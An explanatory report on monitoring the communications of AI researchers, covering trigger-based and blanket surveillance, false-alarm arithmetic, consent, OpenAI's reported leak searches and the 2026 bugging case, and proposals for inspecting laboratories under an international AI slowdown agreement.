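# Monitoring researchers' communications in sensitive AI research: triggers, blanket surveillance and privacy

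## What it means to monitor researchers' communications

Monitoring researchers' communications means copying, scanning or reading the email, chat, documents and code that scientists and engineers write on their work systems, and often recording the files they open and the keys they press. Banks and intelligence agencies have monitored their staff this way for years. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do some of it too, because a few pages of their research can be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign state. Some policy researchers would go further and let outside inspectors watch AI researchers as part of an international halt to the most dangerous work.

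People who dislike monitoring usually picture someone reading everything. Its defenders often reply that software will scan for warning signs and a person will read only what it flags. How reassuring this is depends on the stage at which the software is used, what it scans for and how often it is wrong.

### Collection, scanning and review

Collection means copying or storing messages, screens or keystrokes, whether or not anyone looks at them. Automated scanning means using software to flag certain messages. Human review means a person reads the messages. An employer can store everything and scan it later, or scan messages as they are sent and keep only those the software flags.

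The National Research Council, a body that advised the US government on science, made similar distinctions in *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), its study of interception by American intelligence agencies. In its model, an agency extracts a signal, filters it, stores what passes and then analyses it. The filter uses a "discriminant", a precise description of what to keep, such as all calls from one telephone number to Somalia or all search queries containing the word "sarin". Without a discriminant, the agency stores everything. The council counted data as collected only once the agency had stored it, because many people's traffic shares one cable and a machine has to examine every item to find the wanted ones.

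The council recorded two views on whether that examination by machine already invades privacy. One is that the violation happens when the agency captures the signal, whatever happens next. The other is that processing a signal and finding it irrelevant compromises nobody's privacy. The council took no side. The same disagreement applies in the workplace, since a rule about who may read flagged messages does not help a researcher who believes the violation happened when the messages were captured.

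The word "trigger" is also ambiguous, because a trigger can control any stage of monitoring. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps US agencies guard against threats from their own staff, defines a trigger as a set of logical statements that, applied to a stream of data, produces an alert when something anomalous occurs. Such a rule can start collection, as with a screen recorder that stays off until someone plugs in an unregistered drive. It can start scanning, as with an archive that no software searches until an alarm goes off elsewhere. Or it can determine only what human reviewers read.

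American classified networks work in the last of these ways. The guide requires software that can log keystrokes, capture screens, copy the full content of email and chat, and set triggers. NITTF's technical bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* describes the result as continuous collection across the whole organisation. (UAM, or user activity monitoring, is software that records what a person does on a work computer.) So an agency that records every keystroke and a company that discards almost every message unread can both truthfully call their monitoring trigger-based, because both let a person read a message only after software has detected a defined word, pattern or behaviour.

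### One message, four kinds of monitoring

Suppose a researcher writes to a colleague: "The new data mix beat the old one. I'll send you the settings from home tonight." She only means that she is leaving early and will log in from her company laptop.

Under blanket surveillance, the company stores this message with all the others, and a security officer may open it at any time without a specific reason. Under trigger-based monitoring, software checks the message first, and somebody reads it only if the software flags it. The software flags it if the company's lexicon, its list of suspicious words and phrases, pairs "settings" with "home".

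Targeted monitoring begins with a named person. If a company already suspects a researcher of passing secrets to a rival, an investigator reads her correspondence, including messages she exchanged with colleagues who are not suspects.

An incident-triggered search begins with an event, such as a leak. Suppose a news site publishes details of a model's data mix three weeks after a researcher mentioned it in a message. Security staff search the archive for the phrase, find forty messages, including hers, and ask her about the words "from home". Staff read a fairly narrow set of messages, but the search works only because the company had stored everyone's messages before it knew what it would be looking for.

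There is no sharp boundary between these kinds of monitoring. A 2014 US presidential directive defined bulk collection as collection without discriminants, but the National Research Council pointed out that it defined "discriminant" only by example. Taken literally, the directive would not count collection as bulk if it used even one search term, however broad. The council treated the difference as a matter of degree, with collection being less targeted when a larger share of the stored material is about people of no interest. The same is true of triggers. A lexicon containing "model" and "training" would flag much of what an AI laboratory writes, so the monitoring would in effect be blanket surveillance.

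### Triggers on content and triggers on behaviour

A content trigger responds to what someone wrote. The simplest kind is a lexicon, a list of search terms like the one the US Food and Drug Administration used on five of its own scientists. A classifier, now often a language model, classifies messages by meaning and can in principle distinguish one that gives away a secret from one that only mentions it. A behaviour trigger responds to actions, such as downloading an unusual number of files or opening files unrelated to the person's job.

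*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tests how well language models find insider threats, using a simulated company that contains both sorts of signal. The simulation runs for 51 days and includes three employees who pose a risk. Jordan, who is careless, leaves a password or similar credential in the description of a code change. Tasha, who is disgruntled, starts writing passive-aggressive chat messages and reading other departments' files. Jax, who is malicious, copies files in bulk one night, compresses them the next and moves the archive out on the third. Some signals in the chat logs have nothing to do with the words, such as an innocuous message that is odd only because it was sent at two in the morning.

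Jax also writes in a flat tone to hide any sign of resentment. Two of the ten models that Flynt tested detected the change in Tasha's tone but missed the suppression in Jax's. Content triggers always have this weakness because the writer controls the content. Someone stealing files can avoid using a particular word much more easily than he can avoid accessing the files.

Behaviour triggers can also work without reading the text of messages. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) had language models score activity at another simulated company. For email, they gave the models the recipients and attachments but not the body. The most informative indicator for the larger of the two models tested was the use of removable drives. Logging who wrote to whom and when hardly keeps email private in the ordinary sense, but a researcher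 complaining to a friend about a manager may well prefer it to having the complaint itself scanned.

### Leaks, forbidden research and misuse

The triggers a laboratory needs depend on what it is trying to catch. The most familiar purpose of monitoring is to stop leaks and espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology. Taking that much material leaves traces in file and network logs, so behaviour triggers suit this kind of theft. They also suit the theft of a model's weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained AI system.

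Ideas are harder to monitor than model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, observes that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas algorithmic insights are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak through a chat or a visible screen. Because the secret may be only one sentence long, tracking download volume won't reveal the leak, and a content trigger has to recognise the idea however the leaker words it.

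The second purpose, detecting research that a treaty would forbid, is still hypothetical. A draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for interviews with researchers and for inspectors at selected organisations. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds monitoring software and automated code review as possible methods. Triggers designed to detect theft would miss this kind of violation, because a researcher could work on a forbidden project that their employer had assigned, at normal hours, using only authorised files and sending nothing outside the organisation. Inspectors would need software that can identify the subject of the work, applied to code and experiment logs at least as much as to messages. They would also need an agreed line between permitted and forbidden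 research for the software to apply.

Misuse, the third concern, means using a laboratory's models or privileged access for a harmful end, such as getting a model without its usual safeguards to help with a cyberattack. The evidence is mainly in what a person types into a model, and less in what they tell colleagues. Scher notes that many AI companies already run classifiers over requests to their models to detect prohibited uses. Such classifiers are harder to apply to researchers, because someone testing whether a model will help make a pathogen types much the same words as someone who wants the pathogen. Telling them apart requires information from outside the text, such as whether the person has an approved reason to run the test.

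### How many innocent people a trigger flags

All three purposes involve looking for something rare among many innocent messages, which puts a hard limit on what any trigger can do. Suppose an invented laboratory has 3,000 staff who send 300,000 messages a day, and its software wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand. It would raise about 300 false flags a day, which would take 25 hours to read at five minutes each. The average employee would have an innocent message opened about once every ten working days. If the flags were spread evenly, nearly everybody would have a message read within a year, even though the filter leaves 99.9% of messages unread. In practice, the flags would cluster among people whose ordinary work uses the suspicious words.

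Now count people instead of messages. Suppose 3 of the 3,000 are violators, a base rate of one in a thousand, and a test catches 90% of violators while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It yields 2.7 true suspects on average and 30 false ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, follows from a short formula, in which *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of violators caught and *f* the false-alarm rate:

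precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%

Eleven of every twelve suspects are innocent. Even if the test caught every violator, only 9% of suspects would be guilty. For half of them to be guilty, the laboratory would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are also the limiting factor in the performance of software that looks for hackers. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites studies from the early 2000s in which more than 90% of such systems' alarms were typically false, and in many cases as many as 99%.

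Accuracy figures tend to hide the problem, because a test that flags nobody at the invented laboratory is still 99.9% accurate. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gives the same warning about its own data, which contained 4 threat records and 381 ordinary ones, so a model could be almost perfectly accurate without detecting any threats.

Precision can also mislead when malicious activity is overrepresented in the test data. The best system that Alghamdi and colleagues tried on their simulated company caught 94% of the malicious stretches of activity with a precision of 49%. That is far above 8%, but 46% of the stretches in their sample were malicious, so flagging everything would have done nearly as well. Their figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the innocent stretches, and they acknowledge that precision would be lower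 on a realistic stream. However, the innocent stretches came from just before and after attacks, which makes them harder to clear than ordinary activity, and the two language models were small and well behind the best available in 2026.

The classic version of this calculation also concerns researchers. The US Department of Energy gave polygraph tests to employees of its nuclear laboratories, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the expected results for 10,000 employees including 10 spies, the same base rate as above. The council assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supported. If the test is set to catch most spies, 8 of the 10 fail it, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. If it is set to reduce false positives, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly.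 No setting avoids this tradeoff, and the council concluded that the test was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

### What a second check buys

Doctors only occasionally use imperfect tests to screen for very rare conditions. When they do, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph appears to be, or they have a better one for people who test positive. The council noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up test. It advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee.

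Message monitoring can do better because someone can read the flagged message and check it against other records. Suppose that at the invented laboratory this second check clears 90% of the innocent suspects and keeps 90% of the guilty ones. The number of innocent suspects falls from 30 to 3 and the number of guilty ones from 2.7 to 2.4, so the share of suspects who are guilty rises from 8% to about 45%. However, the two stages together catch only 81% of violators, compared with 90% for the first stage alone.

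That arithmetic assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in Flynt's simulation both stages saw the same misleading evidence. Jax telephones a colleague, Chris, tricks him and then logs in to his account, and the strange login makes Chris look guilty. All ten models connected the call to the login, yet after a full investigation eight of them still named Chris as a suspect. The records also showed Chris working normally on his own devices that day, but only two models treated this as a reason to clear him.

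A second check also puts the people it clears under closer scrutiny. Before anyone in the simulation had done anything wrong, eight of the models flagged one person in 48, about 2% of staff, while an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39. In the main test, Llama again sent 39 innocent employees forward, along with the two real culprits, and the second stage cut the 41 suspects to three. On the usual score, Llama matched much more careful models, but the second stage had received the full activity record and chat history of nearly everyone in the company, which would have been blanket surveillance if a person had done the checking.

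The other common way to reduce false alarms is to require two separate signals before anyone looks. In Flynt's test, that rule could never catch Jordan, whose only offence was exposing one credential, so Flynt also ran a separate scan for credentials. The problem is worse for leaked ideas, because the typical leak may be a single message to one outsider.

No one knows what these rates would be in a real AI laboratory. Flynt and Alghamdi both worked with invented companies. Even for nuclear sites, which have long vetted their staff, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026) lists scarce data among the main obstacles to detection.

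### Three forms of consent

Employers commonly say that monitored staff have consented, but they use the word for very different situations. Consent is freely given when a researcher can refuse, or withdraw later, with no change to her job, pay or access. A laboratory could obtain such consent by asking for volunteers to test a new classifier on their own messages.

Consent is different when it is a condition of the job, because employees can refuse only by finding other work. NITTF's guide requires every employee with a security clearance to sign an agreement acknowledging that their activity on agency networks may be monitored and could be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.

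The weakest form of consent comes from a log-on notice. The guide reproduces a Justice Department banner that reads, "By accessing and using this computer, you are consenting to such monitoring". The banner covers any activity or communication on the system and states that users should expect no privacy. An employee therefore agrees to monitoring just by logging on to read email.

What people consent to matters as well as how they consent. A researcher might accept software that scans her messages and discards them but object to an archive, or she might accept the archive as long as nobody opens it without a flag. The banner does not distinguish between these practices. Staff also cannot easily agree to particular triggers, because an employer has reason to keep them secret from anyone who might evade them. NITTF advises that, ideally, only a few people inside the monitoring programme should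 know all the details. None of these forms of consent covers the other person in the conversation. If a university collaborator writes to a monitored researcher, the laboratory stores her messages even though she has signed nothing and seen no banner.

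## OpenAI's searches of staff messages after leaks

OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to search its staff's messages after leaks. The Information reported this in February 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises the story. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff feed its text into the tool, which can read internal documents, email and Slack messages. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources of the leak.

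The Information relied on only one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or how this version of ChatGPT differs from the standard one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal agent that lets employees analyse company data by asking questions in ordinary language, and that agent already draws on Slack messages and Google Docs. If the leak tool is the same agent with wider permissions, which is only a guess, any employer whose AI assistant reads the company's chat could do much the same.

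An outside event triggers only the scanning and the human review. As in any search triggered by an incident, the company must already have stored everyone's messages, in this case in a form the tool can read. Intelligence agencies cite the same need to look back when they defend bulk storage.

Staff also have no control over this trigger. A researcher who knows her employer uses a lexicon can avoid the obvious words, but she can't stop a journalist from publishing a story that sets off a search of everyone's messages. Journalists write about OpenAI often. If every article with an inside detail counted as a leak, the searches could run weekly and would differ little in practice from continuous scanning.

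### Matching by meaning

Suppose an article reports that a laboratory "has found a better recipe for the text it trains on", and a researcher had earlier written to a colleague, "The new data mix beat the old one." The two sentences describe the same discovery but share no useful keywords, so a search would find the message only if an investigator thought to try "data mix".

Language models can match the sentences by meaning. How OpenAI's tool does it is unknown, but a common method is to have a model convert every stored passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts a sentence from the article in the same way and scores it against each stored passage:

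similarity = (**a** · **p**) / (|**a**| |**p**|)

Here **a** is the list for the article's sentence and **p** is the list for the passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. A score near 1 means the sentence and the passage are very similar. A language model then checks whether the highest-scoring passages contain the published fact.

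This method doesn't need a lexicon, because the article itself is the query. A leaker gains little by avoiding certain words, since the search doesn't depend on them. However, the software has to convert the whole archive before searching it, so a machine has processed every message, including those unrelated to any leak.

A similarity search can also implicate the wrong person, because it always ranks some message first, whereas a keyword search can return nothing. If the leaker passed on a remark heard at lunch, the archive may contain no trace of the leak, but the software will still return the closest messages with their authors' names attached. To avoid a false match, the model or the person reading its answer has to reject all of them.

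### Why access lists implicate innocent people

Once the tool has found a matching file, it lists the people who could have opened it. If 300 of the 3,000 staff at the invented laboratory can open the leaked document and one of them was the source, the other 299 are innocent, and the list's precision is about 0.3%. If records showed that only 40 people had actually opened the document, there would be 39 innocent suspects instead of 299.

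A second leak from the same person narrows the search further, but how far depends on how the laboratory gives out permissions. If it gave them out at random and the second document also had a 300-person access list, about 30 innocent people would appear on both lists, and about 3 would remain after a third leak. In practice, engineers who maintain the computer systems and assistants who organise executives' files can open many documents, so they appear on list after list even when they are innocent.

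The source may not be on any access list, because a colleague may have described the document to her or she may have seen it on someone's screen. Investigators relying on the list would then suspect the wrong people, since it records only accounts and permissions, not who talked to a reporter. Most models in Flynt's simulation similarly pointed to the wrong person when a thief used a colleague's account.

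### The recording device

In a criminal case from autumn 2026, OpenAI investigated a suspected insider after the discovery of a hidden recorder rather than a news article. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on or about 30 September, plugged into a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, but not with espionage or theft of trade secrets.

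OpenAI has confirmed that it found a device, referred the matter to the FBI and dismissed the employee. Alfozan is alleged to have planted the device, but the evidence against him has not been tested at trial. He entered no plea at his first court appearance.

Much of that evidence is physical. In *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, Gioino (2026) described it for Fortune from the FBI's affidavit. The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI copied the card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files. Office cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, although only executives and their assistants could reserve it. OpenAI had no camera inside the room when the device was planted, but on 5 October a camera there filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security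 staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his ID and a second circuit board.

In about mid-August, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent available to OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where important meetings took place. He also allegedly asked, "How about external partners, where would those usually meet with". Between 24 and 30 September, someone using an account linked to his wife allegedly asked a chatbot how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. The FBI connects that account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses. The complaint does not charge his wife.

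OpenAI credits its own technology with finding the suspect. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the company said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and had identified a specific employee. The quoted statement does not specify what the models analysed, which could have been the recorder's software, camera footage, queries to the staff agent, messages or some mixture of these. It also does not connect the investigation to the leak-search tool.

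On 19 October, after the arrest, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

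The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted having no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. They also said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) relays from CNBC. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many included discussions of possible trade secrets. On 25 November the government asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

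### Did searching records catch him?

The questions about meeting rooms are the best argument for searching after an incident. In August they would have looked harmless, and a trigger for questions about which rooms hold six people would mostly have flagged people planning meetings. They became suspicious only after the recorder turned up, and investigators could use them only because a record of them still existed. A search after an incident can look for things that nobody would have thought to define as a trigger. It can also be quick. In this case, the FBI made its arrest nine days after the recorder was found.

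The August questions may have raised an alert, but if so, it did not prevent the planting. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had known about the prompts before it found the device, but the company had not answered by the time of publication.

However, the investigation started with an object found behind a television. The Justice Department says only that OpenAI personnel discovered it, so they may have found it in a routine sweep for bugs or by chance. No published account credits message scanning with leading them to the room. If prosecutors are right, Alfozan had been recording conversations at OpenAI for weeks, and any scanning the company was doing had not stopped him.

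Most of the other alleged evidence was also outside the company's systems. The recordings were on the engineer's own computer. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that he communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family and with ministry representatives on WhatsApp, which a search of Slack and work email would miss. The chatbot prompts came from his wife's account, and it was still unknown in mid-October whether that chatbot was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI would have held private prompts from an employee's household as its chatbot provider, and staff consent to workplace monitoring does not obviously cover those prompts.

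The case therefore gives reasonable support for logging what staff ask workplace tools, so that investigators can check the log after something goes wrong. It gives much less support for searching everyone's Slack and email, because none of the evidence described publicly came from a colleague's messages. Once cameras had shown who was hanging around the room, investigators could in principle have used targeted monitoring, looking up one person's queries without searching everyone else's messages.

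### Too many people with access

Several former employees were not surprised by the discovery of the device, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns, including with top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

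One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

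OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive work. According to one of Reuters' sources, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

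Wide access makes leaks easier and searches for leakers less precise. If 2,000 people can open a channel containing research notes, a tool that lists everyone with access will return 2,000 names. Limiting access to 20 people protects the notes better and puts far fewer innocent people under suspicion after a leak. Researchers interviewed in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

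Restricting access to files slows research, since people can no longer browse their colleagues' work for ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. A company that takes that view may find it easier to leave its files open and search for the culprit after a leak, so staff lose some privacy because of the company's weak security.

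### The risk to whistleblowers

The Reuters story relies on unnamed insiders to describe OpenAI's internal affairs, so it is the kind of article that would reportedly prompt a search. There is no report that OpenAI ran a search in response to it. If it did, a search by meaning would probably rank highly the messages of people who had already complained about security in writing, because those messages most closely resemble the article, whether or not the senders had ever spoken to a reporter. Such a search would therefore tend to find employees who raised their concerns internally first, as companies usually ask them to do.

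Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, mainly those made to authorities, but a ban on retaliation does not stop an employer from finding out who spoke. A more accurate search would cast suspicion on fewer innocent people, but it would also make it easier to identify someone who told the public about a real danger.

As one safeguard, someone outside the security team could read the article before the search begins. That person could approve a search over a stolen training method and refuse one over an allegation of wrongdoing. Some articles would contain both. The reviewer would also need enough independence to refuse a request from executives whom the article embarrassed.

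## Proposals to monitor AI researchers under an international agreement

If governments agreed to halt the most dangerous AI research, every laboratory in the field might have to accept monitoring. OpenAI reportedly searches its staff's messages already, for its own purposes, but under an international agreement an inspector from a rival state could read flagged messages. No such agreement exists, but interest in one has grown. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

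The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until it is safe. Two researchers at the Center for AI Safety have proposed a simpler and much more intrusive plan.

### Why limits on chips would not be enough

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can try to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of 16 would take two years to reach the training limit.

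However, better training methods would erode these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall 81-fold (3⁴) in four years, and the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. The draft would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

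Research is harder to detect than a data centre. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power used for the experiments in each original paper. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and the draft agreement would not require anyone to put a cluster of that size in a monitored facility. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips, which together had about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s.

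Barnett, who also worked on the draft, says these figures omit failed experiments and the private work of closed laboratories, and that only some of the papers included large-scale tests. The computing power used for each innovation has also been growing, and on the current trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden team trying to push the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Its early work could still stay hidden. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world, so it may be easier to track the people who can do the research.

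### Tracking people without reading their messages

The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Article IX of the draft suggests three ways of checking on the people most able to do forbidden research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do such work or now do closely related work, and the researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An international technical body would track where these researchers work. The US and China would also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as companies that were AI laboratories before the halt.

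The precedent for tracking employment is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar record of where AI researchers work might show that a dozen specialists in training methods had all joined an obscure software company. Employment records reveal much less about a person than her messages do. But the halt could last for decades, and governments would track people throughout that time because of a job they once held legally.

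Article IX has an open-ended list of methods but does not require anyone to read messages. Interception falls under Article X, which relies on each government's own intelligence services to check on the others. The parties would promise not to interfere with those efforts or impede them with "deliberate concealment measures". That wording comes from arms control, and Article X leaves open whether encrypting a laboratory's staff chat would count as concealment.

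### Scher's list of 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, published a longer list of 28 options for verifying restrictions on research. Scher warns that some may prove undesirable.

The mechanism closest to ordinary workplace surveillance is employee-monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers. Companies and classified government networks already use similar software, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new. Scher does not specify what the software would record. Inspectors would need enough access to verify compliance, and automated analysis could protect some privacy.

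AI-assisted review would screen all of an organisation's research and production code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors would receive only findings relevant to compliance, such as a notice that some code implements a new training algorithm, without the proprietary details. Based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, Scher ranks this first among the 12 mechanisms for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and monitoring software third.

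Monitoring software can't capture a conversation on a private phone, so Scher also considers controlled workplaces. Researchers would leave their personal devices outside and work in secured rooms like those used for classified material. Inspectors could check network activity and door-badge records, much as some employers do to catch staff with a secret second job. This proposal comes last of the 12. It would close the gap in the software, but it would also extend surveillance from what people write to where they are all day.

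Some other mechanisms begin with a suspicion or a request. Investigators could search a suspect's files and computers under a warrant, possibly approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted. Organisations could keep meeting notes, code changes and computing records for inspectors to request. Intelligence agencies could intercept the communications of known high-risk groups and look for groups that nobody yet suspects. Interviews would supplement written evidence with what people are willing to say or fail to hide.

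Scher thinks automated methods would work best for declared organisations and could protect privacy by default, "only escalating to human review when needed". This would be trigger-based monitoring, but the software would still have to process all the code, and all the messages if an agreement extended the review to them. Cryptographic methods that reveal only matches might limit the information the inspectors' systems obtain from non-matching material.

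Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use these mechanisms for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or for excessive surveillance, and that security could suffer too. Well-meaning officials could also do damage by enforcing the restrictions badly. The draft treaty also acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but defends the plan by arguing that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Its suggested safeguards are multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency. That defence addresses whether to have a halt at all, and a government that accepted it would still have to decide whether the halt required reading researchers' messages.

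Researchers' consent to monitoring would mean even less under an international agreement than it does at one company, because if the agreement covered every major laboratory, a researcher could refuse only by leaving the field. In the United States, government-ordered monitoring would also face constitutional limits that do not apply to a private employer's own searches.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

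Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which inspectors from the US and China would work inside leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and would have read-only access to corporate communications, work logs, code repositories and records of computing use. They would see roughly what a company's chief information security officer sees.

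Choussat and Khoja argue that a verified slowdown need not wait for years of technical research. Sceptics think it must, because countries would accept only verification that protects their secrets, and the available tools could not withstand a determined state, which might extract secret keys from chips or even flip bits with a laser. Choussat and Khoja reply that such tools would be useful but aren't necessary, because inspectors inside the building could read the logs and ask questions. They point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades visiting each other's bases to count nuclear warheads by hand.

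The comparison with arms inspections works better for data centres than for messages, because an inspector who reads a description of a new training method learns the method, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build one. Read-only access prevents tampering, but it doesn't stop people from remembering what they read.

Choussat and Khoja accept that companies would become transparent to a rival country, but argue that little would change because AI researchers often move between companies, publish their work and post breakthroughs on Slack. States can also bribe or coerce insiders and hack company systems. OpenAI employees' complaints to Reuters about a shared code repository lend this argument some support. But an inspector would have an organised, up-to-date archive, while a thief gets only what he can reach and may not know what he missed. A laboratory that had shared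 an idea with only 20 people would also have to show it to foreign officials.

Choussat and Khoja also say, without citing a source, that most AI companies already "record employee screens and keystrokes", so granting access would mostly mean handing over permissions. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, confirms this for Meta's US staff, but Meta paused the programme in June, before Choussat and Khoja published their article. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports that the pause came after employees' data became visible across the company. Holmes and Mann, in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*, name two more companies, though getting training data from employees need not mean recording their screens. These sources cover only three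 companies, so the claim about most AI companies remains unproven.

The proposal could still work, because companies do keep their chat, code and job logs, and inspectors could learn a great deal from those. The pause at Meta is a bigger problem for the suggestion that access would be simple to arrange. Meta had trouble preventing its own staff from seeing such recordings, and Whole-Lab Inspection would open them to two governments.

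It is also unclear how much the messages would add. Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to enforce fairly specific limits, such as a ban on AI systems starting their own training runs, and suggest starting with the jobs that use the most computing power. Job logs and code would contain most of the evidence inspectors need for this, and they make no separate argument for access to communications. The best argument may be that messages can reveal intent that logs don't show, such as a manager's instruction to leave a job out of the log.

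### What inspectors would see, and what they would miss

Whole-Lab Inspection is blanket surveillance, whereas Scher's preferred methods would use software to screen researchers' code and messages for the inspector. But somebody has to check a finding, usually by reading the code or message behind it, so every false alarm would show an inspector material they had no need to see. How well the software protected trade secrets would therefore depend on its precision.

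In their case for Whole-Lab Inspection, Choussat and Khoja treat privacy mainly as a matter of protecting trade secrets and other sensitive information, and give little attention to personal privacy. Work chat also contains remarks about illness, visas, money and politics. Choussat and Khoja warn that a government could bribe or coerce insiders, especially Chinese nationals at American laboratories. A Chinese inspector who could read those employees' messages would more easily find out whom to pressure and how.

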